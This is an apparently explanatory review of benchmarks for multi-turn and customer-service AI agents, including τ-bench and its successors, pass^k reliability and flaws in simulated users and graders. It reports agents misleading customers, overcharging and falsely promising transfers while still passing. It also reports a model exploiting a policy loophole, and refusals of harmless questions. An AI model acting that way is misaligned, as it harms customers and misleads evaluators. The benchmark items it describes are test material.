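They also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the score. Rerunning a failed conversation sometimes succeeds by luck, so the researchers compared edited and unedited reruns of 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Editing raised scores by an average of 8.5 points over rerunning alone. Some of a model's earlier replies can therefore make its later ones worse, while others help.

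Deleting all the replies can make an agent that uses tools fail completely. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) compares this method across several kinds of conversation. The method works well on split instructions, where the user's messages together contain the whole task. On the customer-support benchmark τ²-bench, every model using it scored 0%, because the deleted messages held the results of the tool calls. In Dana's refund conversation, the agent would have lost the order it had just looked up.

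A related limit of the split-instruction design is that the user has all the information and the model only has to collect it, whereas a support agent must find much of what it needs in the shop's records.

### When the user has a change of mind

When an instruction is split into pieces, each piece only adds information, but real users also take back what they said earlier. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user is buying four bags for a correct total of $300, then proposes buying two. The correct total becomes $150 if the user accepts the change and stays at $300 if the user rejects it.

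Compared with the ordinary piece-by-piece conversation, average accuracy fell by another 5.5 points when the user accepted a change and by 8.1 when the user rejected one. Even two neutral questions about an existing requirement lowered it by 4.4 points. A rejected proposal also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when it was included in a single complete message. In conversations that went wrong only after a rejection, 60% of the final answers contained the rejected content, such as the two bags.

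Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, examined three kinds of change. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York might add that the food must be vegan, then move the search to Brooklyn, and finally ask to book a table instead of finding one. The researchers worked backwards from existing benchmark tasks, so that each conversation ended with the original request and they could use the original grader. Most of the user's wording came from templates, which kept it the same for every model. GPT 5.5 had these scores:

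| Conversation | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Web research (BrowseComp+) | Coding (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details added later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches to a new task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two changes of each kind | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

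Adding details late barely affected arithmetic scores but lowered web research scores by 19 points, since late details can make earlier searches useless. Switching tasks did the most harm in arithmetic and database queries. Small differences mean little, because the coding column has only 50 tasks and the two before it have 100 each. The small samples may explain why web research scores were higher with all three kinds of change than with added details alone.

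When each turn restated everything the user currently wanted, GPT 5.5's database score after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received a complete request. Forgetting the request therefore explains only part of the loss. Some other scores in the experiment reflect the scaffold. GPT 5.1's coding score fell from 72% to 0% after task switches, and the researchers found that the model easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files.

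### When each message triggers a search

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Splitting a question across messages can hurt these assistants in two ways, because a vague message makes a poor search query and the model must still combine evidence from several turns. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the three original conditions to 750 questions that each require several facts. They simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, using seven search methods and a version without search.

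When the search query included all the user's messages so far, answer quality fell by an average of 5.1 points, or 11.7%. When it included only the latest message, quality fell by 7.1 points, or 16.3%. Unreliability rose by 47%. The search method that did best on complete questions had the largest drop in quality, so a single-prompt test would have made it look safer than it was.

The concatenated condition, in which the system received all the reworded clues at once, also helped show where the losses came from. For some search methods, much of the loss had already appeared in this condition, which suggests a need for better search queries. One clue, for example, describes a person only as whoever voices the cartoon character Glenn Quagmire, and a search engine may handle that worse than the original question. For other methods, the search found the right documents but the model failed to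 put them together over several turns, which calls for a model that handles conversation better. Repeating earlier clues nearly closed the gap for some search methods.

### When the agent has to ask

In all these experiments, the missing information arrives whether or not the model asks for it. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, built a coding test in which it has to ask. They started with the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which human reviewers had removed unclear tasks. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary, an underspecified request that leaves out information needed for the repair. The agents then worked in three settings:

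- They received the complete report and could not ask questions.
- They received the vague report and could not ask questions.
- They received the vague report and had to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the complete one.

The simulated user answered only from the complete report and a list of the files that needed changes. If the answer wasn't there, it replied that it didn't have the information.

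Every model solved more tasks when it could ask questions, by up to 74% in relative terms, but none matched its results with the complete report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, with 89% of its complete-report score. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the tasks when it could ask, and Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%. They got almost the same amount of information from their questions, so the difference presumably lay in how they used the answers.

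That comparison required the models to ask questions because they almost never did so unprompted. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a complete or a vague report and let them decide whether to ask. The instructions encouraged questions to three different degrees. An agent was correct if it asked about a vague report or proceeded without asking on a complete one, so an agent that never asked would score 50%.

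| Model | Neutral instructions | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, even when the instructions said questions were critical to success. Llama 3.1 asked too often when strongly encouraged to, with questions about 93% of the complete reports.

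The benefit from asking depends partly on how the researchers made the reports vague. Real unclear reports contain more code snippets and error messages than GPT-4o's summaries, so an agent would often start with more information. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which people who report bugs rarely know. Both choices probably exaggerate the value of asking, and the models tested are now old.

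Knowing when to ask for missing information may not be enough for a model to complete a task. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) created 423 conversations in which the task's requirements arrive one per message and a simulated user can answer questions about those still to come. They trained a small classifier to detect from a model's internal activity when it still lacked information. When the classifier detected this, the software made the model ask a question. Across four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, this did not reliably beat letting the model respond as usual. Even when the software was told exactly which turns lacked information, the share of successful conversations was at most 8 percentage points higher than with the classifier. Most of the remaining failures came from how the models used the answers they received.

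## τ-bench: customer service with a simulated customer

τ-bench, short for tool-agent-user, tests whether a customer service agent can combine what the customer wants, what the company's records show they bought, and what the company's policy allows the agent to do. Yao and colleagues built it at the company Sierra and released it in 2024.

The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail tasks are set in an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline tasks involve 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets 15 tools for the retail tasks and 13 for the airline tasks. About half of the tools change the database, for example by cancelling a reservation. The agent also gets a policy document a few pages long.

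The tools enforce only some of the policy. They reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but they will cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the airline's rules. They also accept any number of paid bags the agent enters. A regular member in basic economy gets no free bags and a gold member in economy gets three, so the agent has to check the customer's membership and cabin, then work out the number of paid bags itself.

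### One episode from start to finish

Yao and colleagues illustrate the design with an airline customer called Mia Li, played by GPT-4. Her hidden instructions are to move her latest reservation from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the same day, to have the agent cancel and rebook if it can't do that, and to be concise. The agent's policy gives the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Under the policy, customers can't modify basic economy tickets and can't cancel them more than 24 hours after booking.

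1. Mia asks to change her flight.
2. The agent looks up the reservation. It is a basic economy ticket, booked at 6 p.m. the day before.
3. The agent tells her that she can't change the ticket. Because she booked it only 21 hours ago, it offers to cancel it and book a new one.
4. Mia tells it to cancel, and the agent calls the cancellation tool.

The published example stops there. To carry out the rest of Mia's instructions, the agent would have to find a flight to San Francisco, list the details, wait for confirmation and book it. When the customer has nothing more to ask, the user model sends a stop signal, which ends the episode and starts the grading. The agent can take at most 30 steps.

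| | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The policy, the tools, the conversation, the results of its own tool calls | The customer's instructions, the expected outcome, any record it hasn't looked up |
| Simulated customer | Its own instructions and the conversation | The policy, the database, the agent's tool calls and their results |

Like most real customers, Mia therefore has to rely on the agent to tell her what the rules allow. If the agent wrongly told her it was too late to cancel, she couldn't check, and the mistake would show up only in the final database.

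### Why each task has only one correct outcome

An episode scores 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed to hear. Otherwise, it scores 0.

In one retail task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She can't do both, because the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. Her instructions are to choose whichever saves more money, and to ask how much each would save. The agent can look up anything along the way. It passes if the only change to the database is a return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card, and if "54.04" and "41.64" both appear somewhere in its messages, so it would fail if it wrote "about $54" instead of "54.04".

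This kind of grading works only if every correct run ends with the same database. Suppose Mei's instructions didn't specify how she wanted her refund. The user model might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and one of those runs would fail even if the agent did everything right. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues drafted each customer's instructions, ran the task with a gpt-4-turbo agent, read the conversation and clarified the instructions where needed. They repeated this until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

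The simulated customer's preferences are therefore decided in advance and stay the same in every run, though the conversation can vary. One traveller from New York to Seattle has instructions that cover the earliest departure time, the cabin, whether a stopover is acceptable, how to choose between several suitable flights, the number of bags and the insurance. They also specify which of her two travel certificates to use if the airline accepts only one, and which card should pay the rest. Few real travellers have decided all this before they contact an airline. Many would ask what the agent recommends, or be equally happy with either of two flights. τ-bench can't include requests with two good outcomes, although helping someone choose is a large part of customer service.

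### Succeeding every time

Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This makes sense when a program can test all the attempts and keep one that works. A customer service agent gets only one attempt with each customer, and the next customer with the same problem expects the same result. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

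If an agent's chance of success on a task is *p* and the runs are independent, it succeeds in all of *k* runs with probability *p*ᵏ. The tester doesn't know *p*, only that *c* of *n* runs succeeded. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates for one task are:

- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The probability that every run in a group succeeds is *p*ᵏ, so the estimate is right on average. The second formula gives 1 minus the share of groups in which every run failed. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

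Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and *k* is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight, and 15 ways to choose four from the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Only two runs failed, so any group of four includes a success, and pass@4 is 1.0. The same eight runs can make the agent look perfect or unreliable. (Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.)

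Yao and colleagues tested twelve models in 2024. The best, gpt-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of retail runs and 35.2% of airline runs. Claude 3 Opus scored 44.2% and 34.7%, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 20.0% and 10.8%. The chance that gpt-4o would succeed in all eight runs of the same retail task was just under 25%. These results are now out of date. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88.9% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor.

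If every task were equally hard, the 25% would be about 2% (0.612 to the eighth power), so gpt-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Much of the variation between runs probably came from the customer, because the researchers set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1. The drop from 61% to 25% is therefore best read as a measure of how well gpt-4o coped when customers put the same request in different words.

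An episode cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. At those prices, one run of all 115 retail tasks would cost about $70. The paper puts the cost at around $200, which would be consistent with three runs.

### What went wrong in the failed episodes

Yao and colleagues read the 40 failed episodes from one run of the retail tasks with gpt-4o. Four failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions that the checking had missed. They attributed the other 36 failures to the agent.

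In 20 of these, the agent gave a tool the wrong values or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted a less bright desk lamp, preferably with a mains adapter. gpt-4o offered her two lamps, and she chose the one that was exactly as bright as her current lamp. The researchers count this as the agent's mistake, but note that the simulated customer didn't check what she was agreeing to.

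In nine episodes, the agent broke or ignored the rules. In one of them, Yusuf Rossi wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allows one exchange per order and tells the agent to collect all the items first. gpt-4o exchanged the keyboard on its own, which made it impossible to exchange the thermostat. Yusuf had approved the keyboard exchange without knowing it would prevent the other.

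The remaining seven customers got only part of what they asked for. One had mistyped her address and wanted it corrected on all her orders, but gpt-4o corrected it on only one of the two. Tasks that required more changes to the database were generally harder.

The researchers removed the policy to find out how much the agents relied on it. Without it, gpt-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The retail rules are close to common sense, so a model can follow most of them without reading them. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would follow an unusual policy. The airline rules are harder to guess, but gpt-3.5-turbo lost only 1.2 points without them, presumably because it had made little use of them.

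### Measuring reliability without a customer

Single-prompt tests can also measure reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies pass^k to single prompts that most people find easy, such as one asking how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no tools and couldn't ask questions. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt.

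"Family pass^4" is the product of the pass^4 scores for the four prompts in a family, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. This standard is severe because one mistake can lower the score sharply. If a model answers three of the prompts correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five of six, it has made one mistake in 24 answers. But pass^4 for the fourth prompt is 5/15, so the family scores only 0.33.

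| Model | One attempt | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points below it on family pass^4. Opus's refusals to answer some harmless questions account for 4.4 of those points.

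A model can have a low pass^k because its answers vary between attempts or because it gets the same questions wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues found that questions a model always got wrong caused about half of the shortfall in family pass^4, on average, and questions it answered correctly only some of the time caused the other half. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for one attempt and for four out of four are nearly the same, so it was mostly failing the same questions each time. Comparing pass^k with pass@k on the same prompt separates the two problems, and a τ-bench score could be broken down in the same way.

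The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the questions don't represent everyday use. The benchmark also doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. People got 90.8% of the original questions right when they tried them once each without a calculator, but nobody asked them to answer repeatedly or to try the variants.

Like τ-bench's talkative customer, the variants show whether a small change in the request makes the model fail. *Humanity's First Exam* gives every model exactly the same variants, so a user model can't cause a failure, as it can in τ-bench. But a question about coffee mugs can't test whether an agent looks up the right record or waits for permission. The researchers have published 112 of the prompts and kept the rest private.

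### What the final database can hide

τ-bench doesn't fully test whether an agent waits for permission either. Both of its policies require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before making it but, as in the example of Dana's refund, the final database doesn't show whether the customer agreed.

Task writers can sometimes get around this. In the desk lamp task, the customer also asks to exchange a water bottle, but her instructions tell her to exchange only the lamp if the agent asks for confirmation. An agent that exchanges both items without asking will leave the database in the wrong state. The method works only when the customer's answer changes the outcome, and most people will confirm a request they have made.

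*Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in τ²-bench episodes with perfect scores. In 128 of 140 episodes with Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same step, which the policy forbids. In others, the agent added up prices itself instead of using the calculator tool. Neither would bother a customer as long as the sums were right, so a count of broken rules can make an agent look worse than it is.

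*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports more serious cases. A grading model flagged 63 airline episodes in which Mistral-Large-3 had passed despite breaking the rules or misleading the customer, and the researchers confirmed 60 of them. In one, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. The episode presumably passed because $209 was the correct price. The agent also told a gold member that she was entitled to one free bag when the policy allowed at least three, and it promised several customers a transfer to a human colleague without making one. None of these failures appeared in the part of the database that τ-bench's grader compared.

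The state check can also fail an agent that finds a solution the task writers didn't expect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes an airline task from τ²-bench in which a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The task writers expected the agent to refuse. But the policy lets customers change cabin on any ticket, including basic economy, and change flights on tickets in the higher cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out that the customer could pay to upgrade to economy and then move the flights, which the benchmark marked as a failure.

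It is debatable whether the grader was wrong. The launch post calls the solution legitimate, and Anthropic's testing guide describes it as better for the customer. But Anthropic's system card, a more technical report on the same model, describes the upgrade as a loophole that follows the letter of the policy while defeating its purpose, and notes that the model sometimes proposed moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards. The upgrade alone is easier to defend, because the customer pays for a ticket that allows changes and keeps it. With the downgrade, the customer ends up with a modified basic economy ticket, which the airline prohibits. When the researchers stated in the policy that every route to a modification was ruled out, the model stopped using the loophole.

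The system card describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a basic economy ticket and booked a new one for the dates the customer wanted. Cancelling and rebooking was the right answer in Mia Li's case.

The clause about changing cabins was already in the 2024 airline policy. Yao and colleagues had looked for ambiguity by running gpt-4-turbo and reading the results, which could reveal only the routes that gpt-4-turbo took. A more capable agent may find others, so task writers can't permanently establish that a task has only one correct outcome.

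Anthropic fixed the loopholes and other faults in the set-up and grading of the airline tasks, and sent the changes to the benchmark's developers. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70.0% to 77.4%, which opened a gap of about ten points between them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was repairing a test that its newest model had been failing. But its older Opus 4.1 gained almost as much, rising from 63.0% to 77.9%, which suggests that many of the faults had nothing to do with Opus 4.5's ingenuity. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

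## τ²-bench: what happens when the user is removed

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk, and the agent makes every change to the records. Technical support is different because the customer is holding the faulty device. A phone company's agent can't turn off airplane mode on someone else's phone, so it has to get the customer to do it and then rely on what the customer reports.

Sierra released *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025 to test this. It keeps the retail and airline tasks and adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated user also has tools. The agent has 13 tools, mostly for the company's records. The user has 30, half for reading something on the phone, such as the status bar, and half for changing something, such as airplane mode. The researchers could also remove the user and give the phone's tools to the agent, which let them measure how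 much harder a repair becomes when the agent has to talk someone through it.

### A fault, a fix and a check

A program assembles the telecom tasks from small problems. Each problem has three parts, all of them function calls:

- The fault sets up the problem, for example by turning on airplane mode.
- The fix solves it, using tools that the agent or the user has. Here, the user turns airplane mode off.
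- The check tests the final state, for example whether the phone has service.

One task gives a customer called John Smith two problems at once. His phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. Barres and colleagues publish an episode that runs as follows:

1. John says his phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. The agent asks who he is, and he gives his name and number.
2. The agent looks up his account and asks him to check the phone's connection. The user model calls a phone tool, which returns that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. John mentions airplane mode and the missing signal, but not the SIM card.
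3. The agent asks him to turn off airplane mode. He does, and still has no signal.
4. The agent asks about the SIM card. John checks and says the phone doesn't recognise it.
5. The agent asks him to take the card out and put it back. The signal returns, and John ends the conversation.

The user made four tool calls and the agent only one. In the published run of the same task without a user, the agent made eight calls and wrote no messages.

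The researchers sorted the problems into 15 groups, putting problems that can't occur together in the same group. The program takes at most one problem from each group, which gives 2,285 possible tasks. For each task, it confirms that the fixes together satisfy every check and that the task remains unsolved until the last fix. The researchers then selected 114 tasks with two to nine problems each. These cover three complaints: no service, faulty mobile data, and picture messages that won't send. Mobile data requires service, and picture messages require both, so the average repair grows from 2.3 actions for service to 4.3 for mobile data and 6.0 for picture messages.

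An episode passes if the checks hold at the end. The agent can make the repairs in any order, or find one the researchers hadn't thought of, so correct runs don't all have to end with the same database, as τ-bench requires. But changes that no check covers go undetected. In one mobile-data task, John is willing to buy 2 GB of extra data but doesn't want a different plan. An agent that moved him to a larger plan anyway could still pass a check on his internet speed.

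### The formal model

Barres and colleagues describe an episode as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is a standard mathematical model of several decision-makers who share a world that none of them can see in full. Their version has seven parts:

- The state is everything that is true at one moment, including the company's records, the phone's settings and the history of the conversation.
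- The actions are what each side can do. The agent and the user can each call one of their own tools or send a message, and only one of them acts at a time.
- The observations are what each side sees, namely the results of its own tool calls and the other side's messages.
- The transition function gives the new state and the new observation after each action. If the agent enables roaming on John's line, for example, his phone can then connect abroad.
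- The reward function turns the state into a score from 0 to 1.
- The message space contains everything the two sides could write to each other.
- The instruction space contains the user's scenario and the agent's policy.

The process is decentralised because the agent and the user choose their actions separately. It is partially observable because the agent can't see the phone and the user can't see the company's records. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, which holds here because the state includes the whole history.

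τ-bench fits the same model, with a user who has no tools. In the telecom tasks, a user who pressed buttons unprompted could leave the agent with an out-of-date idea of the phone's settings. The researchers ruled this out by telling the user model to use a tool only when the agent asks. If the agent asks for several actions at once, the user has to reply that it can do only one at a time. A real customer might change a setting without mentioning it, or do three things in one go.

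### Scores with and without the user

The researchers tested four models as agents, always with gpt-4.1 simulating the user. They set the temperature to 0 for both the agent and the simulated user and ran each task four times. As an agent, gpt-4.1 succeeded in 74% of retail runs, 56% of airline runs and 34% of telecom runs. On telecom, o4-mini scored 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49%.

They then ran gpt-4.1 and o4-mini on the telecom tasks in two further conditions.

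| Condition | What the agent receives | Who operates the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The policy | The simulated user |
| No user | The policy, reworded, and a ticket that summarises the problem and says what counts as success | The agent |
| Supplied plan | The policy and the correct sequence of tool calls for both sides | The simulated user |

Adding the user lowered the score by 18 points for gpt-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. Adding those points back to their scores with a user implies that they solved about 52% and 67% of the tasks without one, so gpt-4.1 failed almost half the time even with direct control of the phone.

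Supplying the plan also raised both models' scores above those in the normal condition, and helped o4-mini more. The researchers then tried a more detailed policy, with a workflow for each type of problem. It helped slightly in the normal and no-user conditions but lowered both models' scores when they already had the plan. The researchers suspect that having two sets of directions confused the models.

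Long repairs were hard in every condition. With a user, scores were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Removing the user raised scores by 30 or 40 points on short tasks, but by less than 20 on long ones. Barres and colleagues take this as a hint that talking to the user is not the only bottleneck. They are probably right, but the gap shrinks partly because scores with a user are already near zero on long tasks. The gap there can't be much larger than the score without a user, which also falls as tasks get longer.

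### What the gap measures

Barres and colleagues attribute the 18- and 25-point differences to communication and coordination. However, removing the user also changes what the agent knows, what it reads and what can go wrong.

The ticket is the most obvious difference. In John's case, it includes his name, his number, the symptom and his criterion for success, which is that the status bar shows a signal. It doesn't mention airplane mode or the SIM card. In the normal episode, the agent learned everything but the criterion from John's first two messages, so the ticket saved it little work. The criterion partly replaces John's feedback, since he would have continued the conversation if he still had no signal. An agent working alone has to decide when to stop.

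An agent with the phone's tools also gets its information first-hand. The no-user agent learned about both airplane mode and the SIM card from a single reading. John passed on only half of that reading, so the other agent had to ask again. This is a real disadvantage of working through another person, but its size depends on how much the user model leaves out.

Some differences have little to do with how well the agent communicates. Removing the user removes any mistakes the user model makes and the confused or anxious manner of some users. The researchers also reworded the policy so that "ask the user to do X" became "perform action X". One change makes the task harder instead, because the agent has to choose among the phone's 30 tools as well as its own 13.

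A fourth condition would have helped, with the user in place and the ticket given to the agent at the start. If gpt-4.1's score had then risen from 34% most of the way to 52%, much of the gap would have come from the missing ticket, whereas a score still near 34% would have meant that the missing information mattered little. Laban and Hayashi's concatenated condition was a similar control for their split instructions. Without such a control, the drops of 18 and 25 points measure the effect of putting this particular simulated user between the agent and the phone, but not how much of that effect comes from poor communication by the agent.

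### Easy and difficult customers

In some tasks, the researchers gave the user model a persona, a short description of the person it plays. The easy persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and confirms each instruction. The difficult one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds terms like "VPN" baffling, gives information only when asked, and fears that restarting the phone could delete precious photos. In the remaining tasks, the user model gets no persona.

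Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. When the simulated user had no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Testers therefore can't assume that a simulated user without a persona behaves like an average customer.

These differences are hard to interpret because each task has only one persona, which the researchers assigned at random. With 114 tasks and three settings, each group has about 38 tasks, and some of the difference between groups may come from the tasks themselves. Running every task with every persona would have separated the effect of the persona from the effect of the task. The researchers also acknowledge that τ²-bench does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, including how an expert has to adapt explanations to what a novice understands.

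### How often the simulated user goes wrong

To check the user model, pairs of annotators read conversations in which gpt-4.1 played both sides. They judged whether each user message followed the general guidelines and the task's instructions, used the phone's tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. An error counted as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

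| Domain | Conversations read | Any user error | Critical user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

(A caption in the paper says that telecom had no critical errors, but its data and main text both give 6%.)

Many of the airline and retail errors were minor, such as breaking the turn-taking rules. Most of the critical ones came from users who left out an instruction or ended the conversation too soon. One retail customer confirmed a change to an order and sent the stop signal in the same message, so the agent could not make the change. An airline customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but instead told the agent to look for other flights.

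In all eight telecom errors, the user signalled a transfer to a human before the agent had made one. Barres and colleagues credit the low error rate to the phone's tools, which give the user model facts to report and limit what it can do. That is plausible, but the telecom instructions also contain fewer conditional preferences than many of the airline and retail ones. Giving tools to the airline and retail users would be a fairer test, but the researchers haven't tried it.

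These rates look much worse than the τ-bench figures. Yao and colleagues blamed the customer's instructions for only four of the 40 failed retail episodes they read. Part of the difference comes from the denominators. Those four episodes are 10% of the failures but only 3.5% of the 115 episodes in that run, whereas the later audit's 12% is a share of all the retail conversations it covered, including successful ones.

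The rate of critical user errors in the retail audit can also be expressed as a share of failed runs. As an agent, gpt-4.1 failed 26% of its retail runs. If the audited conversations failed equally often, and every critical user error led to a failure, critical user errors would be present in 12 of every 26 failures, or 46%. The same calculation gives 30% for airline and 9% for telecom.

The retail figures still differ when both are calculated as shares of all episodes, at 3.5% and 12%. The audits also looked for different things. Yao and colleagues counted four cases, all faults in the written instructions, and blamed the agent even when the customer hadn't checked what she was agreeing to, as with the desk lamp. Barres and colleagues had annotators compare every user message with the instructions, which is more likely to expose such a lapse. The 12% is also imprecise because it represents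 six conversations out of 50, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%.

### What user errors do to pass^k

User errors matter most when a tester requires repeated success. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but the simulated user independently makes a critical error in 12% of conversations. The agent succeeds in 88% of single runs, but its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs (pass^8) is 0.88⁸, or about 0.36. With the airline error rate of 13%, pass^8 would be 0.33, and with the telecom rate of 6% it would be 0.61.

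Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some instructions are harder to follow than others. If the user model always failed on the same 12% of tasks and never on the rest, pass^8 would be 0.88, the same as the single-run score. If it failed 48% of the time on a quarter of the tasks and never on the rest, the average would still be 12%, but pass^8 would be about 0.75. Because the average error rate is the same in each case, a tester has to audit several runs of each task to find out which case is closest to what happens.

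Errors by the simulated user cause a small share of a weak agent's failures but can cause most of a strong agent's, in which case pass^8 mainly measures the reliability of the user model. High scores can also show that user errors have become rarer, since an agent can't score 99% if its simulated users make the task impossible 6% of the time.

### τ³-bench: corrected tasks, documents and voice

Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026, according to Victor Barres's *news* page. It corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions in tasks from all three existing domains, and adds tests of document search and voice calls. In its release post, Sierra credits many of the corrections to outside audits, especially Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified, and several to Anthropic. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton HAL's leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of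 the original 50 airline tasks.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) replaced the short policy with 698 documents from a fictional bank, covering accounts, cards and internal procedures and totaling about 195,000 tokens. The 97 tasks each require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after finding them in the documents.

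The simulated customer follows rules that depend on what the agent does. In one example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The researchers used GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort as the user model. Annotators found critical user errors in 4 of 194 conversations (2%). At that rate, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be about 0.85 if the errors were independent.

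GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort had the best score, 25.5%, and no agent exceeded 13.4% on pass^4. Shi and colleagues then removed the need to search, much as Barres and colleagues had removed the user, by giving agents exactly the documents they needed. GPT-5.2's score rose to 32.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 24.7% to 39.7%. Finding the right documents was therefore only part of the difficulty. The customer was present throughout, so these results don't show how much the conversation itself lowers scores.

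Some failures did involve the conversation. In about 23% of them, the agent searched inefficiently or made an assumption instead of asking what the customer meant. In about 4%, it accepted a claim it should have checked. One customer said the bank had approved all his disputed transactions and asked for the credits. Many agents issued the credits even though the system had just shown that a dispute was still under review.

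### The same tasks by phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 278 of the retail, airline and telecom tasks over a simulated phone line. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words and a speech program reads them aloud. In the clean condition, callers have American accents and don't interrupt. The realistic condition adds other accents, background noise, lost fragments of sound and interruptions.

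| Agent | Text | Clean voice | Realistic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's voice agent | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's voice agent | – | 31% | 26% |

The best voice agent scored 34 points below GPT-5 when its audio was clean and 46 to 47 points below when it was realistic. But the models differ, so speech can't account for the whole gap. With clean audio, xAI's agent came within three points of GPT-4.1, which also answers without extended reasoning. Reasoning made a large difference. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that by April 2026 a new xAI voice model that reasons had reached 67%, up 29 points from the previous best in about two months.

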